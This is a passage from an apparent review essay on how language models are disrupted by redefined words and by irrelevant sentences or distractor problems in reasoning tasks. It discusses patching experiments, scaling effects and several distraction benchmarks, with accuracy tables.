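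When the new meaning came from another item, the distractor's logit fell further, by 6.02, but the target's fell by 8.04. Lowering the distractor's logit is therefore not enough to restore the margin if the target's falls as much. In the successful patch, the margin still returned because the distractor's logit fell. This reading needs some care because logits have no fixed zero point. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding the same amount to all of them does not change the output. Separate log probabilities for the two words would show more clearly which one had moved.

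Wang's abstract says that the behavioural and internal results converge, but the discussion is more cautious. The patching tests used only opposites, the one type for which a stronger usual meaning did not predict more interference. The discussion therefore says that the patching results can't explain why stronger associations interfere more in the other three types.

### From small models to large ones

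Wang's regression links larger models to less interference on average, but the two families tested at two sizes show a more complicated pattern:

| Models compared | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | 2.31 to 2.71 | 2.58 to 1.72 |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | 1.67 to 2.33 | 2.56 to 1.31 |

As models get larger, interference grows in the base models but shrinks in the instruction-tuned ones. The decline in tuned models matters more in practice because most people use them, but it is uneven across the types of redefinition. In the tuned Qwen models, interference on words with several meanings rises from 2.41 to 3.39 nats. The tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma shows no average interference on opposites but 4.38 nats on arbitrary redefinitions.

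Much larger base models have also had trouble with redefinitions. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task in which the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Every series of models did better than chance at its smallest size, but more than half, including Chinchilla and PaLM, were at or below chance at their largest. The result fits Wang's base models and is a reason not to assume that size alone solves the problem.

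Extending a trend line to larger models is also unreliable. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured a different effect, small models' tendency to repeat a failed action, and its fitted line reached zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moved that point to between 20 and 79 billion, which the paper gives as a reason not to trust the figure. Wang's 11 models cover a similarly narrow range.

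In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) ran the nearest test on a somewhat larger model. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 870 redefinitions, such as "letter" meaning "mouse", each followed by an unfinished sentence, such as one about a cat chasing something small and grey. The model mostly followed the redefinitions. On average, they raised the probability of the substituted word ("letter") from 0 to 59 percent and cut the probability of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 percent.

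But adding one more sentence often reversed this preference. When Goworek and Dubossarsky inserted an ordinary sentence about a mouse before the unfinished one, the model on average preferred "mouse" again. So in a model larger than any of Wang's, competing evidence can change the preferred answer as well as the margin. It is less clear whether "mouse" is wrong, because the instruction specifies how to read "letter" but doesn't forbid the word "mouse", and the added sentence shows that "mouse" is still in use.

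I expect the usual meaning to still have some influence in large models, since they learn the same associations from text, but I can only guess how much. The patching results are even harder to apply to large models. Zhang and Nanda tested their methods only on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and a model with many more layers might process a definition at different points.

### Whether a smaller margin is an error

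Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, study what they call semantic override, in which a model reasons coherently but breaks a definition given in the prompt and so gives the wrong answer. Wang uses similar language for a milder effect, describing override failures as "quiet" and locating them in next-token probabilities.

One argument for Wang's usage is that a definition stipulates what a word means. If a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", the new meaning is not in doubt, so any extra probability the model still gives "hospital" departs from the instruction. But a language model's probabilities are also predictions about text, and people do slip back into a word's usual sense after redefining it, so some extra probability for "hospital" could be reasonable.

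Wang also gives a narrower standard, that the usual meaning should not stop the model from answering "forest" where the definition applies. Gemma-2-2B-IT meets that standard by a wide margin on the "doctor" item. When the margin is smaller but the answer is still correct, the effect is interference rather than an error, as it is when people name the ink color slowly but correctly.

A smaller margin can still lead to errors if the model samples its answers. In the invented example, a model that always gives its most probable answer outputs "forest" every time. A model that samples from its probabilities outputs "hospital" one time in a hundred with the neutral word and one time in five with "doctor". Heimersheim and Nanda prefer margins for finding small effects that accuracy would miss, but recognise that accuracy is, in some sense, what people care about. For work with glossaries or contracts,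 Wang's study would be more useful if it reported both measures.

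## Irrelevant material added to reasoning problems

When an irrelevant sentence lowers a model's accuracy on arithmetic problems, the wrong answers may not show what caused them. In a Stroop test, if a model answers "bronze" when asked for the ink color of the word "Bronze" in denim ink, the answer shows that the word caused the error.

### One irrelevant sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, GSM-IC, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and added one irrelevant sentence before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the model has to give Jessica's age. The researchers added that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. Like the colour sentences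 that Zhao and colleagues added to their prompts, this sentence does not change the correct answer, which is 24.

OpenAI's code-davinci-002, reasoning step by step, solved 95.0 percent of the original problems but only 72.4 percent of a sample of problems altered by adding one irrelevant sentence. Its accuracy was 63.1 percent when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7 percent when it was not. Input length can't explain much of that gap, because both versions add only one sentence. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall accuracy on the altered problems to 77.8 percent.

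Shi and colleagues name the use of the irrelevant number as a common error, but they don't count it. One of their examples shows why a count would help. A bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence mentions that a neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. Under three styles of prompt, the model gave three wrong answers:

- $960, after taking the 10 months as the time between soap purchases
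- $96, after forgetting that a bar lasts two months
- $192, after multiplying the twelve months by two instead of dividing

Only the first answer uses a number from the added sentence, but all three lower accuracy equally.

### Whole problems as distractors

The main recent study of irrelevant material is by Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. They borrow a distinction from educational psychology between intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of a task, and extraneous load, which comes from how someone presents it. Their benchmark keeps the target problem and its answer fixed and surrounds it with other complete problems of the same type. There are three types:

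- **Mathematics.** Julia starts with 195 scones, shares 5 packs of 7, gets 23 back and loses 5. The model has to work out how many she has left (178).
- **Context.** A five-step chain links invented names. The sediment Wesalu becomes Wigaha, which becomes Huna, and so on until Sexefe. The model has to name the sediment at the start.
- **Analogy.** Pairs of related words carry codes, such as "nevada : ho" and "las vegas : !ho". The model has to infer the rule, here adding an exclamation mark in front, and apply it to a new pair.

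In the first two types, the prompt ends by repeating the target question, with an instruction to answer only that one. A mathematics distractor doesn't state its own answer, so a model would have to solve the wrong problem to give it, whereas in a Stroop item the model only has to copy the printed word.

### The number of distractors

Gupta and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 200 problems in each condition. They label conditions by the total number of problems in the prompt, so their "50" means one target and 49 distractors. The average accuracies were:

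| Distractors | Mathematics | Context | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.3% | 93.3% | 75.5% |
| 4 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 51.4% |
| 9 | 87.8% | 93.8% | 41.9% |
| 19 | 86.8% | 90.8% | 38.3% |
| 49 | 75.3% | 78.6% | – |

In mathematics and context, the first 19 distractors lower the score by 2.5 points, and most of the drop comes after that. In analogy, the first four lower it by 24 points.

The size of the drop varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B falls from 96.5 percent without distractors to 80.0 percent with 49, and Llama-3.1-8B falls from 74.5 to 44.0 percent. Qwen3-14B goes from 92.5 to 91.0 percent, a change well within sampling error.

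Some scores rise with a few distractors. The largest rise is for Llama-3.1-8B on context problems, from 80.0 percent with no distractors to 93.5 percent with four, which is too large to be noise. The extra chains may help the model by showing what sort of material the question is about. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports a similar effect for the base version of the same model. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model favoured words such as "love" and "football", but when a sentence about Russian in Russia came first, it favoured "Spanish". A distractor can therefore clarify the task without adding relevant facts, and an accuracy score shows only the net effect.

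### Similar distractors

In a second test, Gupta and colleagues kept the number of distractors fixed and varied how closely they resembled the target. For mathematics, a dissimilar distractor might be about Gavin's catches in a ball game, while a similar one is about Julia's cookies and requires different operations. The baselines without distractors come from the test that varied the number of distractors.

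| Task | No distractors | Dissimilar | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (9 distractors) | 89.3% | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| Context (9 distractors) | 93.3% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Analogy (4 distractors) | 75.5% | 52.3% | 21.0% |

Similarity does no harm in the context task, where, as Gupta and colleagues point out, the names in the question identify the right chain. It does moderate harm in mathematics and severe harm in analogy, where the score is 21.0 percent. The analogy prompt lists only three possible rules, so a model that guessed among them would score 33 percent. Something is therefore leading the models to choose the wrong rules.

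The distractors are the likely source, since similar distractors apply a different rule to the same sort of word pair. With four distractors, only one of the five problems follows the target's rule. A model that took its rule from a randomly chosen example would be right 20 percent of the time, which is very close to the models' average, though individual models range from 12 to 27 percent.

It is less clear that these answers are mistakes. The printed prompt calls for "the symbolic transformation", as if there were only one, and only the topic links the new pair to any of the examples. When the distractors share that topic, the prompt gives a model little basis for choosing the target's rule. The analogy result is the study's best evidence that models adopt a rival answer, but it may mostly show how they respond to contradictory examples.

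### Captured answers, confusion and length

Gupta and colleagues report only whether answers were correct. They suggest that people given similar distractors might base an answer on one of them, but they don't count such answers from the models. Their results therefore have no equivalent of the word intrusions that Zhao and colleagues and Hou and colleagues counted.

These errors would be easy to count in mathematics, because each distractor is itself a problem with a known answer. The answer to the problem about Julia's cookies is 258, so a model that says she has 258 scones has answered the distractor instead. A model could also mix the two problems. If it used the 33 returned cookies instead of the 23 returned scones, it would answer 188, which is wrong for both problems, so one would also need to check the written reasoning.

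Suppose that three models each solve 180 of 200 problems without distractors and 150 with nine. These invented counts show what could lie behind the same drop:

| | Correct, no distractors | Correct, nine distractors | Answers taken from a distractor | Correct, blank filler of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 180 | 150 | 45 | 180 |
| Model B | 180 | 150 | 2 | 180 |
| Model C | 180 | 150 | 2 | 150 |

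Models A, B and C have the same accuracy as one another, both with and without distractor problems. Model A solves a distractor instead of the problem it was given. Model B rarely does this, but the distractors still disrupt its reasoning. Model C does just as badly when blank filler replaces the distractors, so their content may have no effect on its accuracy.

Rearranging a prompt can lower a model's accuracy even when nothing is added. When Gupta and colleagues interleaved the lines of ten mathematics problems, average accuracy fell from 89.5 to 55.1 percent, although each line was labeled with the problem it belonged to. Both versions had the same distractors and the same amount of text, so the extra errors came from the order of the lines.

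### Longer input without distractors

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that length alone can also lower accuracy. The researchers put blank spaces as filler between the facts of a problem and the question. In a stricter version, they masked the filler so that the model could draw only on the facts and the question, and only the distance between the two changed.

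With 30,000 masked tokens added, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K problems fell by 19.6 points from 86.1 percent. On the simpler task of adding three listed numbers, it fell by 50 points from 97.0 percent. Accuracy mostly fell less for the commercial models, which the researchers could test only with blank spaces. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2.

Gupta and colleagues' mathematics problems are perhaps 70 tokens long each, so 49 distractors add around 3,500. In Du and colleagues' masked test, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.7 points on GSM8K with 3,750 added tokens, though it lost about 11 on two other tasks. The same model lost 30.5 points with 49 of Gupta and colleagues' mathematics distractors. Length probably explains some of that loss, but not most of it. This comparison is rough because the problems differ. Running the benchmark with blank filler instead of distractors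 would show how much of the loss is due to length.

Length is much less of a confound in the similarity results, because both conditions have the same number of distractors. The 8-point loss in mathematics is therefore better evidence of competition between problems than the 14-point loss from adding 49 distractors.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, held length constant in a different way. They hid a passage containing the answer to a question among other passages, usually about 128,000 tokens in all, and varied the share of "hard" distractors, which were on the question's topic but did not contain the answer. Most of the drop in performance came with the first few hard distractors. On one set of questions, the first tenth of hard distractors accounted for 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop, compared with 10 percent if the decline had been linear.

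They explain this by competition for the fixed total of attention, which may also make long Stroop lists harder. If *p* is the share of hard distractors, and *a* and *b* are the total weights that the distractors would have if all were easy or all were hard, the answer passage receives roughly this share of attention:

1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*)

Gao and colleagues estimate that, in the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information, a hard distractor token carries about 340 times the weight of an easy one. When a tenth of the distractors are hard, they take 0.1 × 340 / (0.1 × 340 + 0.9), or about 97 percent, of the attention that goes to distractors, so adding more hard ones makes less difference. This account is plausible, but artificially sharpening the model's attention lowered its accuracy, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the mismatch with its training.

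They also removed passages step by step. Cutting the input from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens helped about equally whether they removed hard distractors or random ones, so most of that gain came from the shorter input. Removing the hard ones was clearly better only when almost none were left.

This pattern helps explain Gupta and colleagues' curves. Accuracy drops steeply at once on analogy tasks, where the distractors introduce competing rules, but drops late on mathematics and context tasks, where dissimilar distractors mostly add length.

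Gupta and colleagues also found a difference between the number of distractors and their similarity when they trained a small network to recognise high-load prompts from a model's internal activity. When they left one type of load out of the training, the network still recognised prompts with more distractors almost perfectly (0.989, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it barely distinguished similar distractors from dissimilar ones (0.579). "Extraneous load" therefore seems to be a label for several different problems rather than a single quantity.

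### What newer models do

Later benchmarks vary the distractors more systematically than GSM-IC. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built problems from graphs of linked quantities, which let them control where a distractor entered. They found that distractors affected both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors improved models' performance, including on problems outside the range of the training set.

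Models that reason at length resist distractors better, but they still lose accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026) tested mathematics problems in Bangla. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 53.7 to 13.0 percent when distractors were added. Reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens as standard ones. Quantities belonging to a related person or object caused the most errors, much as on-topic sentences did in GSM-IC.

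In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20 percent. In the printed examples, the models use the added details in their reasoning, which looks like capture, but examples can't show how often this happens. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) offers more systematic evidence. A small Qwen3 reasoning model gave far more attention to the distractor when it got a problem wrong than when it got one right. Harder problems could produce the same correlation if they make the model search more widely.

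The strongest models do well on some of these tests. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 reasoning models on logic puzzles in which each statement changes the clothes, location or other attributes of certain people, and the question is about one person. Many models became much less accurate as puzzles grew from 20 to 50 statements, but GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. Length had the largest effect overall, though longer puzzles also require more reasoning. Accuracy was lowest when relevant and irrelevant statements were mixed in intermediate proportions. Replacing relevant statements with distractors also leaves fewer changes to follow, which helps explain why accuracy wasn't lowest in the puzzles with the most distractors.

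GPT-5 did much worse when Gupta and colleagues added irrelevant passages to a test on real contracts. It had to extract the clause that answered a question, and was scored from 0 to 100 on word overlap with the correct clause. GPT-5 scored 68.5 with only the right passage, 40.8 with 49 random passages from other contracts added, and 29.1 with 49 similar ones added. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 78.0 to 53.6 with the random passages and 40.5 with the similar ones. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

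Some of the loss may come from a fairly understandable mistake, in which the model answers from the wrong contract. Many contracts contain the same types of clause, so a passage from another contract could answer the question as worded. Gupta and colleagues excluded such passages from the similar distractors but don't mention doing so for the random ones. Comparing each wrong answer with the distractor passages would show how often a model had copied a clause from them.
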